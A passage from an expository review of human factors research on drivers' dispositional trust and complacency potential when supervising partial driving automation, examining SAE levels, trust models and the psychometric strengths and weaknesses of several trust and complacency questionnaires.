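# Dispositional trust and complacency potential in drivers supervising automation

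## What drivers supervise, and what trust and complacency mean

Dispositional trust is a person's fairly stable tendency to trust automated systems in general. Complacency potential is a person's general tendency to monitor automation less than is appropriate, and researchers infer it from a questionnaire, not from behaviour. Both ideas belong to human factors research, which studies how people work with machines. Much of the concern with complacency came from aviation. Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019) recount in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* that investigations of several major incidents pointed to pilots who had not adequately monitored an automated system. Researchers now apply the same ideas to cars that steer and control their own speed while a human driver keeps watch. If a questionnaire could identify the drivers likely to look away too much or notice a failure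 too late, trainers and designers could act before a crash.

People can trust automation too much or too little. Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), a review that much of the later work builds on, describes the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, who did not intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. The review also describes paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit. A questionnaire that only sorted people into trusting and distrusting would therefore not show which of them were safe.

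### The driver's task under partial automation

SAE International's *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) divides driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). At Level 2, partial automation, the car steers and controls its speed at the same time, typically by combining lane centring with adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the vehicle ahead. The driver is still driving, and *Levels of Automation*, from the US road safety agency NHTSA, summarises the role as "You drive, you monitor." According to the SAE chart reprinted in *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), from the education group PAVE, the driver "must constantly supervise" and must steer, brake or accelerate as needed.

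A driver supervising automation has to watch the traffic much as if steering by hand, while also knowing whether the system is on, judging whether it can cope with what is coming, and taking over if it can't. *Levels of Automation*, a guide from the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, an industry association, describes a Level 2 driver as always ready to take control "with or without warning". If the car starts to follow a faded lane marking towards a barrier, the first sign of trouble may be the car's own movement.

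At Level 3, the system handles the whole driving task under limited conditions. The person in the driver's seat may look away from the road but must drive when the system requests it. At Levels 4 and 5, the system never requires anyone to take over. SAE International's 2014 summary of the levels, *Automated Driving*, called the line between Level 2 and Level 3 a key distinction. That distinction matters for research on trust because reading a message for ten seconds is a lapse in supervision at Level 2 but consistent with the system's design at Level 3. A Level 3 study usually measures how well people respond to a request to take over, while a Level 2 study can also measure whether they notice, unprompted, that they need to respond. A questionnaire might predict only one of these two outcomes.

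An SAE level applies to the feature engaged at the time, not to the car as a whole, so a driver can move between levels within one trip. The level describes the role that the design assigns to the driver, whatever the driver actually does. SAE International gives the example of someone who stops monitoring the road while using adaptive cruise control (Level 1) but still has the role of driver. By the same reasoning, a driver who treats a Level 2 feature as though it were Level 3 does not change its level. That driver is overrelying on the feature, which means relying on it beyond what it can handle.

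### Trust and its layers

Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. The agent can be a machine, such as the system that steers a partially automated car. The driver wants to arrive, cannot be sure that the system will hold the lane through the next bend, and may be hurt if it doesn't.

Calling trust an attitude settles a disagreement in the earlier literature. Some researchers had defined trust as an expectation, others as a willingness to be vulnerable, and others as the state of vulnerability itself. Lee and See sorted these definitions with a framework from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour where circumstances allow. In this framework, trust is an attitude, and reliance, the act of leaving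 a task to the system, is a behaviour. Separating the two makes it possible to ask whether trust predicts reliance, and leaves room for other causes of reliance. Lee and See list workload, awareness of the situation, self-confidence and the effort of switching the system on. For example, a tired driver may leave lane centring on while trusting it very little, and a driver who trusts it completely may still steer by hand for pleasure.

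Lee and See use "calibration" for the match between a person's trust and what the automation can do, and "overtrust" for trust that exceeds it. They also describe trust in terms of "specificity". A driver with highly specific trust would rely on lane centring on a clear motorway but doubt it in roadworks. A trait questionnaire cannot measure calibration on its own, because it produces one number per person and calibration depends on the person, the system and the conditions together. A high score for dispositional trust therefore does not measure overtrust, since the same attitude could suit a very capable system and be dangerous with a poor one.

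The most common way of dividing trust comes from *Trust in automation* (Hoff and Bashir, 2015), which distinguishes three layers of variation: dispositional trust, situational trust and learned trust. Hoff and Bashir based the layers on a review of 101 papers, containing 127 studies, published between January 2002 and June 2013. Each paper had to report an experiment in which people used an automated system to achieve a goal, and had to measure a relationship between trust, or a behaviour related to trust, and another variable. The studies covered many kinds of automation, and the review period ended about half a year before SAE International first issued its levels. The model is therefore general, and driving researchers adopted it later.

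Walker and colleagues (2023), in *Trust in automated vehicles*, spell out the layers for driving:

- Dispositional trust is the stable tendency that a driver brings to any automated system. Walker and colleagues connect it with age, gender, culture and personality.
- Situational trust is trust at one moment, such as while the car overtakes in heavy rain. It varies with the road, the weather, the driver's self-confidence and what the car is doing.
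- Learned trust comes from knowledge and experience of one particular system, and it builds up over many situations.

Initial trust is the trust a driver has in a particular system before first using it, and it falls between dispositional trust and trust based on experience. Walker and colleagues call it "initial learned trust", because a driver may already have read the manual, seen news reports or talked to an owner. To illustrate how trust then develops, they cite a road study by Beggiato and colleagues (2015), in which 15 drivers new to adaptive cruise control read the relevant part of the manual and then drove the same route ten times over two months. Average trust rose steeply after the first drive and had settled by the fifth. This shows that trust in one system can change within a few drives, while dispositional trust is by definition roughly stable. However, the group was small,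 the system was Level 1, and an average curve cannot show whether the drivers who were most trusting at the start were also the most trusting at the end.

Walker and colleagues find the line between two of the three layers, situational and learned trust, unclear, and they think researchers who use the terms interchangeably have confused the literature. A driver's trust on the tenth wet bend, for example, concerns that bend but also depends on the previous nine. Walker and colleagues propose a coarser division into expectations (dispositional and initial trust) before the driver first uses the system and calibration (situational and learned trust) afterwards. It is a separate, empirical question whether drivers' questionnaire answers divide along any of these lines.

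The idea of trust as a trait is older than research on automation. Lee and See trace it to the psychologist Julian Rotter, who treated trust in other people as a general expectation that a person builds up from many experiences. His Interpersonal Trust Scale had a retest correlation of 0.56 over seven months, so people's rank order was only moderately stable. Research on human relationships cited by Lee and See suggests that a predisposition to trust has the most influence when a situation is ambiguous, and less as the relationship progresses. If the same holds for cars, dispositional trust should predict behaviour better on a first drive than after two years of ownership.

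### Complacency, and the rate to measure it against

Complacency refers to behavior. The standard definition comes from Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, and Merritt and colleagues restate its three conditions: a human operator is monitoring an automated system, the operator monitors less often than is optimal or than some norm requires, and performance suffers as a result. Poorer performance includes missing a failure, making an error by following the system, and responding late.

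Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency under multiple-task load, when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention. They attribute it largely to where operators direct their attention. Supervising partial driving automation is different, because the automation takes over much of the manual work that would otherwise compete. A phone or a conversation may compete instead, but the driver is free to put those aside. The laboratory findings may carry over to driving despite these differences.

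The second condition is the most problematic because it requires deciding what rate of monitoring is suitable. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki raised this objection in *Attention and complacency* (2000). A missed fault alone does not show how often the operator was looking, and even an operator who looks as often as they should will miss some faults. Merritt and colleagues similarly argue that inferring complacency from an error is somewhat circular, because the definition of complacency already includes the error it is supposed to cause.

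Missing a failure can be weak evidence that a driver is complacent, as an invented example shows. Suppose a symbol on the instrument panel turns amber for two seconds when the steering system is struggling. Because drivers must also watch the road and mirrors, they can glance at the panel only briefly, and at most once every five seconds. A driver who does so will catch the symbol 40% of the time, and a complacent driver who glances every 20 seconds will catch it 10% of the time. If 100 drivers of each kind are tested once, on average 60 of the good monitors and 90 of the complacent drivers will miss the symbol, and 10 complacent drivers will catch it by luck. Of those who miss it, 40% were monitoring as well as anyone could. A single miss therefore raises the probability that a driver is complacent from 50% to only 60%.

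Many researchers have used eye trackers to record where people look. This removes the circularity, but it still requires a norm for how often people should look at each task. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* describes an attempt to calculate that norm for a flight simulation in which one of several tasks was automated. The researchers assigned penalties to different ways of dividing attention and found the strategy with the lowest penalty. The best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was. When they applied the model to data from an earlier experiment, people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than they should have. But those people became more efficient over time, which the researchers considered inconsistent with complacency as the explanation.

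This result appears to conflict with another view in the literature. Merritt and colleagues report Parasuraman and Manzey's remark that operators seem to favor their manual tasks, and add that this strategy may be rational, particularly when the automation is very reliable. On that view, a driver who checks less after months of faultless service may be responding sensibly to the evidence, whereas in the sampling model the faultless service would not change the best strategy. The two need not contradict each other, since the best strategy depends on the tasks and on the penalties the modeller assigns to looking and to missing something. Researchers therefore need to specify those penalties before they can call monitoring suboptimal.

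The SAE chart clearly requires constant supervision in Level 2 driving, but it is hard to measure drivers against that standard because nobody keeps their eyes on the road without interruption, even when steering by hand. Researchers still have to choose a criterion, such as the share of time a driver looks away, the longest single glance, or the change from the same person's manual driving, and a driver could pass on one and fail on another. Gaze is also an imperfect measure of attention. Merritt and colleagues cite two 1997 experiments in which complacency persisted even when researchers moved the automated task to the centre of the screen, where people could hardly avoid looking at it.

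### From a trait to a response

A late response is a behaviour, overtrust is an attitude in which the driver trusts the system to do more than it can, and complacency is a shortfall in monitoring. The driving literature does not always keep these concepts separate. Walker and colleagues write that slow or inadequate responses to automation failures can often be interpreted as overtrust, which they note other researchers call complacency. That interpretation will sometimes be right, but a driver can also respond late because the failure was hard to see, or because they saw it at once but braked clumsily.

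Complacency potential is a questionnaire score, and a person with a high score may never have been complacent in a car. Merritt and colleagues treat it as similar to dispositional trust but distinct from it, arguing that workload can draw people away from monitoring even a system they trust very little. Their questionnaire therefore includes questions about monitoring, whereas the questions on the older 1993 scale are mostly about confidence in various machines.

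Most research in this area assumes, openly or not, that these concepts form a causal chain: a driver with high dispositional trust comes to trust a particular system more, so the driver monitors it less and therefore responds later when it fails.

Other factors affect each step. Initial trust also depends on reputation and what the driver has read. Monitoring depends on workload and, as Walker and colleagues suggest, on whether drivers believe they could regain control if they had to, so a confident driver might look away from a system they trust only moderately. The response to a failure depends on driving skill and how fast the failure develops.

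A simple calculation shows what this does to prediction. Suppose that dispositional trust correlates at 0.5 with trust in the particular system, that this trust correlates at 0.3 with reduced monitoring, and that reduced monitoring correlates at 0.3 with a slower response. Suppose too that the relationships are linear and that each variable is connected to the later ones only through the next in line, with no direct path from the trait to the response and no outside cause, such as age, acting on several of them at once. The correlation between the two ends of the chain is then the product of the links:

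0.5 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.045

These numbers are illustrative and do not come from any study. The table follows the trait along the chain. Its last column gives roughly how many drivers a study would need for an 80% chance of detecting each correlation at the usual 5% significance level.

| Dispositional trust correlated with | Correlation | Variance shared | Drivers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in this system | 0.5 | 25% | 30 |
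| Reduced monitoring | 0.15 | 2.3% | 350 |
| Slower response to a failure | 0.045 | 0.2% | 3,900 |

None of the links in this example is unusually weak for psychology, yet the trait barely predicts the response. A questionnaire directly about monitoring would involve fewer links. If its score correlated with reduced monitoring at 0.3, then under the same assumptions it would correlate with the response at 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, which is twice as high but still small.

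These assumptions may not hold for real drivers. The trait could affect the response in another way, for instance if trusting people hesitate longer before overriding a machine even when they are watching it closely. A direct path of 0.1 would raise the total correlation from 0.045 to 0.145. Monitoring may also affect trust in turn. Walker and colleagues describe a feedback cycle in which drivers adjust their trust by observing what the car does, and they point out that other activities interfere with that observation. A driver who looks away misses the small errors that would have been a reason to trust the system less, so reduced monitoring can sustain the trust that led to it.

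In an experiment with 40 drivers, a correlation has to reach about 0.31 to be significant at the 5% level. That is roughly seven times what the chain predicts between trait and response in this example, so a null result would not refute the chain. If the correlation is significant, either chance or another path must explain why it is so much larger than predicted.

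## The questionnaires and what they measure

In most questionnaires on trust and complacency potential, a person marks how far they agree with each of a series of statements, called items, usually from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Researchers reverse the marks for statements worded in the opposite direction, then add or average all the marks into one score. What that score can predict depends heavily on what the statements are about. Someone may believe that automation works very well and also that a person should keep an eye on it, so a questionnaire about the first belief is a poor measure of the second.

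Researchers usually report two checks on a scale. The first is internal consistency, the degree to which people answer its items in the same direction. Researchers usually measure it with Cronbach's alpha, which normally runs from 0 to 1, and many want at least 0.7. The second is factor structure, the way the items group into factors, which are sets of items whose answers rise and fall together. A scale meant to measure one tendency should have one main factor.

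Low internal consistency in a scale weakens any prediction made from it and can hide a real relationship. Suppose a tendency truly correlates at 0.30 with how often drivers look at the road, and a scale with an alpha of 0.34 measures that tendency. Even with perfect eye tracking, the expected correlation falls to 0.30 × √0.34, or about 0.17.

### The Complacency-Potential Rating Scale

The oldest scale still in use comes from Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1993), in *Automation-Induced "Complacency"*. In their view, complacency potential might lead to complacent behaviour only when combined with another factor, such as heavy workload, fatigue or inexperience with the equipment. If so, a well-rested driver with a high score might supervise well on a quiet road.

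They began with 100 statements, which they wrote after reading pilots' incident reports and questionnaires about attitudes to computers, and talking to engineers and psychologists. In one report, a captain re-entered the cruising altitude in the flight computer, which deleted an altitude restriction for a point on the route. The pilots had different pages of the computer open, and neither saw the restriction disappear. The aircraft crossed the point 1,000 feet too high. The captain thought confidence in the aircraft had made the crew moderately complacent.

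Most statements on the finished scale are not about that cockpit but about the consumer technology of the early 1990s: cash machines, programming a video recorder, and searching a library by computer instead of card catalogue. A typical statement is "I feel safer depositing my money at an ATM than with a human teller." Another is about whether the respondent would choose computer-aided laser surgery to remove a tumour. The only printed item about driving describes a person who has set cruise control below the speed limit but still worries when passing a police radar trap, in case the control isn't working. This item is the closest to supervision, but it is about worry over a fault rather than the habit of checking for one.

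Sources disagree about the length of the scale because they count different things. Four readers chose 20 of the 100 statements. Four of the 20 were fillers to check that people were answering conscientiously, which leaves 16 scored items and a possible total of 16 to 80. The published table of items lists only 12. The missing four belong to a factor that Singh and colleagues labelled General Automation, and they quote two of these items in the text, including "I often use automated devices." Merritt and colleagues could not obtain the missing four and used the printed 12. Totals on the 12-item version run from 12 to 60, so comparing them with 16-item totals requires converting both to averages per item.

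Singh and colleagues gave the questionnaire to 139 undergraduates with an average age of 20. The mean total was 57.7, or 3.6 per item, so the students leaned towards a favourable view of automation. A factor analysis produced five factors that together explained 53% of the variation in the answers. They took one factor, General Automation, to reflect general attitudes and named the other four as components of complacency: confidence (four items), reliance (three), trust (three) and safety (two). This is why descriptions of the scale usually mention four factors rather than five.

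The reported consistency is very high, with an alpha of 0.90 for the whole scale and between 0.82 and 0.97 for the factors. These figures are difficult to reconcile with the factor analysis in the same paper. If all items have the same spread of answers, alpha has an upper limit that depends on the number of items, k, and on the eigenvalue of the largest factor, λ, which expresses how many items' worth of variation that factor accounts for:

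maximum alpha = k/(k − 1) × (1 − 1/λ)

With 16 items and the reported eigenvalue of 3.05, the limit on alpha is 16/15 × (1 − 1/3.05), or about 0.72. Unequal spreads among the items could shift the limit somewhat, but an alpha of 0.90 would still be surprising. When Merritt and colleagues gave the 12 printed items to a larger sample, alpha was 0.74 for the whole scale, 0.71 for confidence, 0.39 for reliance, 0.38 for trust and 0.34 for safety. These later values are probably the better guide, and they give little support for interpreting the small subscales separately.

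Stability over time looks better. Three months after the first session, 44 of the 139 students completed the scale again by post, and their two scores correlated at 0.87. But less than a third of the sample replied, and those who did may have answered more carefully than the rest. The correlation also doesn't show why the answers were stable.

The 2019 study tested the old scale's structure as well as its consistency. It used confirmatory factor analysis, in which researchers specify in advance which items belong together and measure how well that arrangement reproduces the correlations in new data. Two common measures of fit are RMSEA and CFI. An RMSEA above 0.10 usually counts as poor, and a CFI of 0.90 or more usually counts as adequate. The four-factor arrangement had an RMSEA of 0.12 and a CFI of 0.71. Treating all 12 items as a single factor was hardly any better, with an RMSEA of 0.11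 and a CFI of 0.76.

Merritt and colleagues suggest several reasons for the poor fit: outdated technologies in the items, the four missing items, and the small original sample. On sample size, they cite research in which factor analysis recovered the correct structure in 40% of samples with five people per item and 60% of samples with ten. Singh and colleagues had between seven and nine people per item, depending on whether the fillers are counted, so their four factors may well partly reflect chance.

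Many later studies ignored the factors anyway and used one total score. That total has acceptable consistency, but the single-factor model doesn't fit well either, so two people with the same total may hold different beliefs. For example, one may trust medical scanners and dislike cash machines, while the other does the opposite. Neither pattern is obviously related to whether the person would monitor a self-steering car.

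### Alleviating Workload and Monitoring

The replacement scale, the AICP-R, has ten items. Merritt's team wanted the items to reflect the newer view of complacency as a matter of attention. They therefore left out named devices, partly so that the scale would not go out of date, and set many items in busy situations. If an item gave no reason not to monitor, they expected nearly everyone to claim they would monitor often.

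The researchers recruited 500 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for short tasks, and paid them 50 cents each. They removed 25 for careless or extreme response patterns, leaving 475 people aged 19 to 75. They randomly split this sample in half, explored the structure of the new items in one half and tested that structure in the other. The items fell into two groups of five, and a two-factor model fitted the second half adequately, with an RMSEA of 0.08 and a CFI of 0.92.

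The Alleviating Workload items are about delegating to automation. One is "Automation should be used to ease people's workload", and others are about handing tasks over when life is busy. Alpha was 0.84. People agreed strongly, averaging 4.03 out of 5.

The Monitoring items are about watching automation once it is running. Three of them express little need to watch, or some cost in doing so:

- "Constantly monitoring an automated system's performance is a waste of time."
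- "It's not usually necessary to pay much attention to automation when it is running."
- "Carefully watching automation takes time away from more important or interesting things."

The remaining two items are worded in the opposite direction. One states that people should pay attention to an automated aid's performance, and the other that the respondent is likely to watch carefully for errors even when busy. Almost everybody agrees with the first, which averaged about 4.0 before reverse-scoring, so it distinguishes poorly between people and is the weakest of the five. Alpha for the five items was 0.77.

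Scores on the two new scales correlate at only 0.14, or 0.21 after correction for measurement error. Merritt and colleagues concluded that the two should be kept as separate scales. A study that adds all ten items into a single "complacency potential" score combines two nearly unrelated attitudes, and a driver could get a high total simply by liking labour-saving devices.

Alleviating Workload correlates at 0.54 with the 1993 complacency scale, and Monitoring at 0.05. Alleviating Workload correlates at 0.56 with the general propensity to trust machines, and Monitoring at 0.16. The 1993 scale correlates at 0.54 with that propensity, or roughly 0.67 after correcting for the imperfect consistency of both measures. That isn't high enough to call them the same thing, but the 1993 scale has far more in common with dispositional trust than with attitudes to monitoring. A null result with the 1993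 scale would therefore leave open whether attitudes to monitoring predict complacency. Several laboratory studies have compared the scale with how well people actually monitor.

The division between handing over a task and watching the automation makes practical sense for partial driving automation. The Alleviating Workload scale may help predict whether a driver switches on lane centring, as Merritt and colleagues suggest for automation in general. The content of the Monitoring scale is closer to whether the driver then watches the system.

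The items don't name devices, however, so respondents may not be thinking of cars when they answer. Someone who agrees that "It's not usually necessary to pay much attention to automation when it is running" may have a dishwasher in mind, which makes the opinion sensible, but it would be dangerous in a Level 2 car. Most respondents knew automation from common, low-stakes examples such as in-car navigation, and Merritt's team acknowledge that nobody had yet tested their assumption that complacency potential carries over from one technology to another. The item about more important or interesting things is hard to interpret for a different reason, because a driver may find supervision tedious and still do it conscientiously.

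### What the Monitoring score predicted

The 2019 study tested the new scales against how often people said they would monitor automation. Respondents imagined that they were very busy and rated how often they would monitor it in several situations, including riding in a self-driving car and using the autopilot of a passenger jet full of people. The ratings ran from 1 (never) to 5 (constantly). Respondents did not supervise any real automation, and they gave these ratings in the same online survey in which they completed the scales.

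Scores on the Monitoring scale correlated at −0.38 with people's ratings of how often they would monitor in the imagined situation. The abstract reports a correlation of −0.42, but the tables show that this figure is a regression coefficient, meaning that each extra point on the scale went with a rating 0.42 points lower. The correlations with the same rating were −0.07 for Alleviating Workload and −0.08 for the 1993 scale, neither statistically significant.

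The published text contradicts itself about what the negative sign means. The results section states that "those who scored higher on the monitoring scale were less complacent", but the discussion states that "higher scores on this scale were associated with lower preferences to monitor". The scale's name adds to the confusion, since "high on Monitoring" sounds like it describes somebody who monitors a lot.

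The wording and scoring of the items show that the discussion is right. Three of the five items describe watching as unnecessary or as having a drawback. According to a note to the table of items, the authors reversed the other two before calculating the figures. A high score therefore means that a person sees less need to monitor. The outcome is labelled "hypothetical complacency", but its scale runs from never monitoring to constantly monitoring, so a high score there means more monitoring. The natural reading of the −0.38 correlation is then that people who see less need to watch automation tend to say they would watch it less.

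Neither score appears to have been reversed at a later stage. The Monitoring total correlates positively with Alleviating Workload (0.14), as expected, because the individual items of the two scales mostly correlate positively once scored as described. A reversed total should correlate negatively. If the outcome had been reversed so that high scores meant complacency, the results would imply, implausibly, that people who call monitoring a waste of time say they would do the most of it, and that people with the highest expectations of automation are among the keenest to check it. The five item means average 2.81, whereas the correlation table gives a scale mean of 3.00, but this small discrepancy does not affect the sign.

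Anyone using the scale with drivers should therefore expect high scorers to look at the road and the system less. The sentence in the results section implies the opposite, so a researcher who relied on it could take a finding that supports the scale as evidence against it.

A correlation with a magnitude of 0.38 is moderate for predicting stated behaviour and corresponds to about 14% of the variance. If both scores follow a normal distribution, about 62% of people with above-average Monitoring scores will be below average in how often they say they would monitor, compared with 50% if the two scores were unrelated. The Monitoring score also has incremental validity, meaning that it adds to what other measures predict. All the existing scales together explained 6% of the variance in the outcome, and adding the two new scales raised this to 16%, with Monitoring responsible for nearly all of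 the gain.

The relationship with real behaviour is probably weaker. The Monitoring items are about whether people watch automation when they are busy, and the imagined situations are about whether they would watch a particular automated system if they were busy. These questions are so similar that people who like to give consistent answers will produce a correlation between them whatever they do in a car. Merritt and colleagues point out that people may also monitor more when the stakes are real, which would leave smaller differences between individuals for a questionnaire to predict. They recommend eye tracking and measures of how quickly people notice failures as much stronger tests.

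The choice of situations also affects the result. The original list had five more, involving less dangerous automation such as a robot vacuum cleaner and a spell checker. The researchers dropped these because the answers formed a separate factor and contained mostly error. The separate factor suggests that people's intentions to monitor a spell checker do little to predict their intentions in a self-driving car, which counts against the idea of one general tendency across all machines.

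### Propensity to trust machines

Stephanie Merritt's six-item Propensity to Trust Machines scale, from 2011, is a simpler measure of dispositional trust. Its items include "I usually trust machines until there is a reason not to" and, reverse-scored, "For the most part, I distrust machines." In the 2019 sample, the scale had an alpha of 0.89, and a single-factor model fitted reasonably well, with a CFI of 0.98 and an RMSEA of 0.09. By these standards, it is a better instrument than the 1993 complacency scale.

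Most people score high on the scale, with an average of 3.92 out of 5 and a standard deviation of 0.65. If the scores were normally distributed, about 8% of people would fall below the midpoint, or roughly three drivers in an experiment with 40. Such an experiment mainly compares people who trust machines with people who trust them more, and can show little about those who distrust them.

The scale had a correlation of −0.15 with imagined monitoring, or about 2% of the variance. More trusting people said they would monitor slightly less, which fits the idea that trust reduces monitoring. The content of the items may explain why the link is weak. Someone can trust machines "until there is a reason not to" and still watch for a reason. A driver who agrees with that statement might readily switch on lane centring, watch it closely for the first hour and stop using it after it handles one bend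 badly.

Some trust questionnaires combine a few propensity items with questions about one particular system. Moritz Körber's Trust in Automation questionnaire, which driving researchers often use, has three propensity items. They concern whether the person would rather trust a system than mistrust it, whether automated systems generally work well, and whether one should be careful with unfamiliar automated systems (reverse-scored). Other items concern the system at hand, including its reliability and predictability. A total score therefore mixes dispositional trust with initial or learned trust, and only the propensity items are useful for measuring the trait.

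Three items are also few for a reliable score. If they correlated as strongly as the six items on Merritt's scale, their alpha would be about 0.80, compared with 0.89 for the six. The caution item may well correlate less strongly with the other two, because a person can reasonably believe both that automated systems generally work well and that people should be careful with a new system.

*Trust in Automation (TiA)* (2025), an entry in the HRI Scale Database, which rates questionnaires for human-robot interaction research, gives the TiA questionnaire 62% on a checklist of good practice in scale development. The raters credited the questionnaire with defining trust but judged that its final items do not capture trust as defined. It defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to an automated system's actions, whether or not the user can monitor or intervene. This definition suits a passenger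 better than a Level 2 driver, who must monitor the system and intervene when needed.

In 2019, Jessup and colleagues addressed another weakness of broad scales by using propensity items that refer specifically to automation. A person asked about "technology" may think of a phone or a kettle, which do little automatically. A narrow question should generally predict a narrow outcome better than a broad one does, but a question can be too narrow to measure a general disposition. An item about trusting cars that steer themselves might predict quite well how drivers supervise such a car, but an owner's answer would depend largely on experience with their own car.

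### The perfect automation schema

Some people expect automation to be flawless. Mary Dzindolet and colleagues introduced the term "perfect automation schema" for this expectation in 2002, after observing that people who held it lost more trust when the automation made errors. A driver with this expectation might watch too little before a failure and stop using the system entirely after it, which complicates the usual picture of the trusting driver as the one at risk.

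In 2015, Merritt and colleagues developed a ten-item measure with two parts, high expectations and all-or-none thinking. The first includes statements such as "Automated systems can always be counted on to make accurate decisions." The second covers the belief that automation either works perfectly or doesn't work at all, as in "If an automated system makes an error, then it is broken." In their study, only all-or-none thinking predicted a drop in trust after errors.

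The measure did less well in the 2019 sample. Merritt and colleagues first removed the reverse-worded items, which had also performed badly in 2015, leaving four items on high expectations and three on all-or-none thinking. The alphas were 0.69 and 0.64, and the two-factor model fitted poorly, with an RMSEA of 0.13 and a CFI of 0.86. The two parts correlated at 0.60, compared with 0.05 and 0.38 in the earlier samples. Such a large variation between samples makes it hard to claim that these are two distinct beliefs.

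Even so, high expectations had the second-strongest relationship with imagined monitoring, at −0.25, and correlated at 0.26 with the Monitoring scale. Before the new scales were added to the analysis, this was the only existing measure that made a statistically significant contribution of its own. This makes sense, because someone who believes a system is always accurate has little reason to check it, while someone who tends to trust machines may still expect occasional mistakes. Asking how often people expect automation to fail may be more useful for predicting supervision than asking how much they trust it.

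### A newer scale, and trust in people

The most thorough attempt to measure dispositional trust in automation is the PTT-A scale, which Scholz, Kraus and Miller (2024), in *Measuring the Propensity to Trust in Automated Technology*, developed alongside an equivalent scale for trust in people. They collected 609 items from 52 existing trust questionnaires and found that many did not measure trust at all, but something related, such as enjoying the use of a system. They then selected and rewrote items to cover four facets:

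- Competence is the belief that automated systems are able to do what people need.
- Benevolence is the belief that they are well-intentioned.
- Integrity is the belief that they follow ethical principles.
- Trusting stance is a readiness to choose trust when the outcome is uncertain, and to feel good about doing so.

Benevolence and integrity are odd traits to attribute to lane centring, and participants judged about 35% of the items about them impossible to answer properly for technology. The researchers kept those items because the answers to them followed much the same pattern as the answers to the rest.

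The main analysis used responses from 669 British adults in an online panel, with an average age of 51. The facets correlated strongly (median 0.78), and the best-fitting model had one general factor common to all the items. For most purposes, PTT-A therefore gives one score, from either a 14-item or a six-item version. Both versions correlated above 0.9 with the general factor from the full set of 47 items.

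Trust in automation and trust in people were related but distinct. Their latent correlation (an estimate with measurement error removed) was 0.45, so they share about 20% of their variance. Trust in automation also correlated with an interest in technology, whereas trust in people did not. A general trust questionnaire like Rotter's would therefore be a poor substitute for one about automation.

Some participants completed the 14 automation items again about a year later, a much longer interval than the three months in the 1993 study. Scholz and colleagues describe the retest reliability as acceptable and comparable to that of agreeableness, a standard personality trait. A stable score could still reflect people's experience with particular machines.

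To find out what the scale predicts, the researchers showed participants two short videos, each of a different robot introducing itself and showing some movements. Participants rated how trustworthy each robot seemed and whether they would want to use it. They also imagined playing an investment game in which they could send up to £10 to a partner, either a stranger or an unfamiliar robot. The amount sent would triple, and the partner could then return some of it.

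PTT-A predicted ratings of the robots and the intention to use them better than trust in people did. Across the outcomes, including the game, it explained 1 to 17 percentage points of variance beyond trust in people, 1 to 8 beyond a measure of interest in technology, and 1 to 10 beyond six broad personality traits. How much the scale adds depends greatly on the outcome, and interest in technology accounts for part of what it predicts.

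In the game, both kinds of trust predicted how much money participants would send. Trust in automation had no particular advantage as a predictor when the partner was a robot, although it did when participants rated a robot. Scholz and colleagues suggest that an imagined partner may have been too unrealistic for a fair test.

Overlap in content may have strengthened the relationship between PTT-A scores and the ratings of the robots' trustworthiness. The researchers collected those ratings with an older trust questionnaire that includes the statement "The system has integrity", and integrity is one of the facets of PTT-A. The participants had never used the robots, so the ratings represent initial trust. The results are good evidence for the first link in the chain from trait to response, from dispositional trust to trust in a particular system, for robots on a screen. They provide no evidence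 about how closely anyone would watch a robot. Scholz and colleagues list automated driving among the areas that future studies should test.

### The scales compared

The table shows what each scale covers. The last column gives the correlation between scores on the scale and how often people in the 2019 study said they would monitor automation in imagined situations. A negative number means that people with higher scores tended to say they would monitor less.

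| Scale | What a high scorer believes | Any items about monitoring? | Correlation with stated monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complacency-Potential Rating Scale (1993) | Everyday automated devices are reliable, safe and useful | No, in the 12 printed items | −0.08 |
| AICP-R: Alleviating Workload | It makes sense to hand tasks to automation when busy | Only indirectly, in an item about giving more attention to other tasks | −0.07 |
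| AICP-R: Monitoring | Running automation needs little watching | Yes, all five | −0.38 |
| Propensity to Trust Machines | Machines deserve trust by default | No | −0.15 |
| Perfect automation schema: high expectations | Automation makes accurate decisions | No | −0.25 |
| Perfect automation schema: all-or-none thinking | Automation that makes an error is broken | No | −0.09 |
| Körber's propensity items | Automated systems generally work well and deserve trust | No, though one is about caution with unfamiliar systems | Not tested |
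| Jessup and colleagues' automation-specific version | Automation deserves trust by default | No | Not tested |
| PTT-A | Automated systems are capable and well-intentioned, and worth relying on | No | Not tested |

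## Laboratory monitoring tasks outside driving

Several researchers have tested complacency questionnaires on people who supervised automation that actually failed, so they could measure missed failures rather than stated intentions. Most of these tests use the same computer task, which simulates a simplified cockpit. Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman, who wrote the 1993 complacency scale, also used this task to test whether automation makes people complacent at all.

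### The flight task

The screen has three windows. In the first, the participant uses a joystick to keep a drifting circle centred. In the second, they switch pumps on and off to hold two fuel tanks at a set level. The third has four engine gauges, which the automation monitors. When a pointer moves off centre, the automation normally turns on a red warning light and corrects the fault in four seconds. Sometimes it misses the fault. The green "OK" light then stays on, and the participant has ten seconds to notice the pointer and press the right key before the fault clears by itself.

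*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports two experiments with 40 people. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes the procedure in detail for 24 adults aged 19 to 43. Each ten-minute block contained 16 faults. One group had automation of constant reliability, which caught 14 faults in every block for half of the group and nine for the other half, leaving the rest to the participant. A second group had automation that alternated between these two levels from block to block. Everyone completed 12 blocks over four sessions, and the automation stopped working in the last two blocks.

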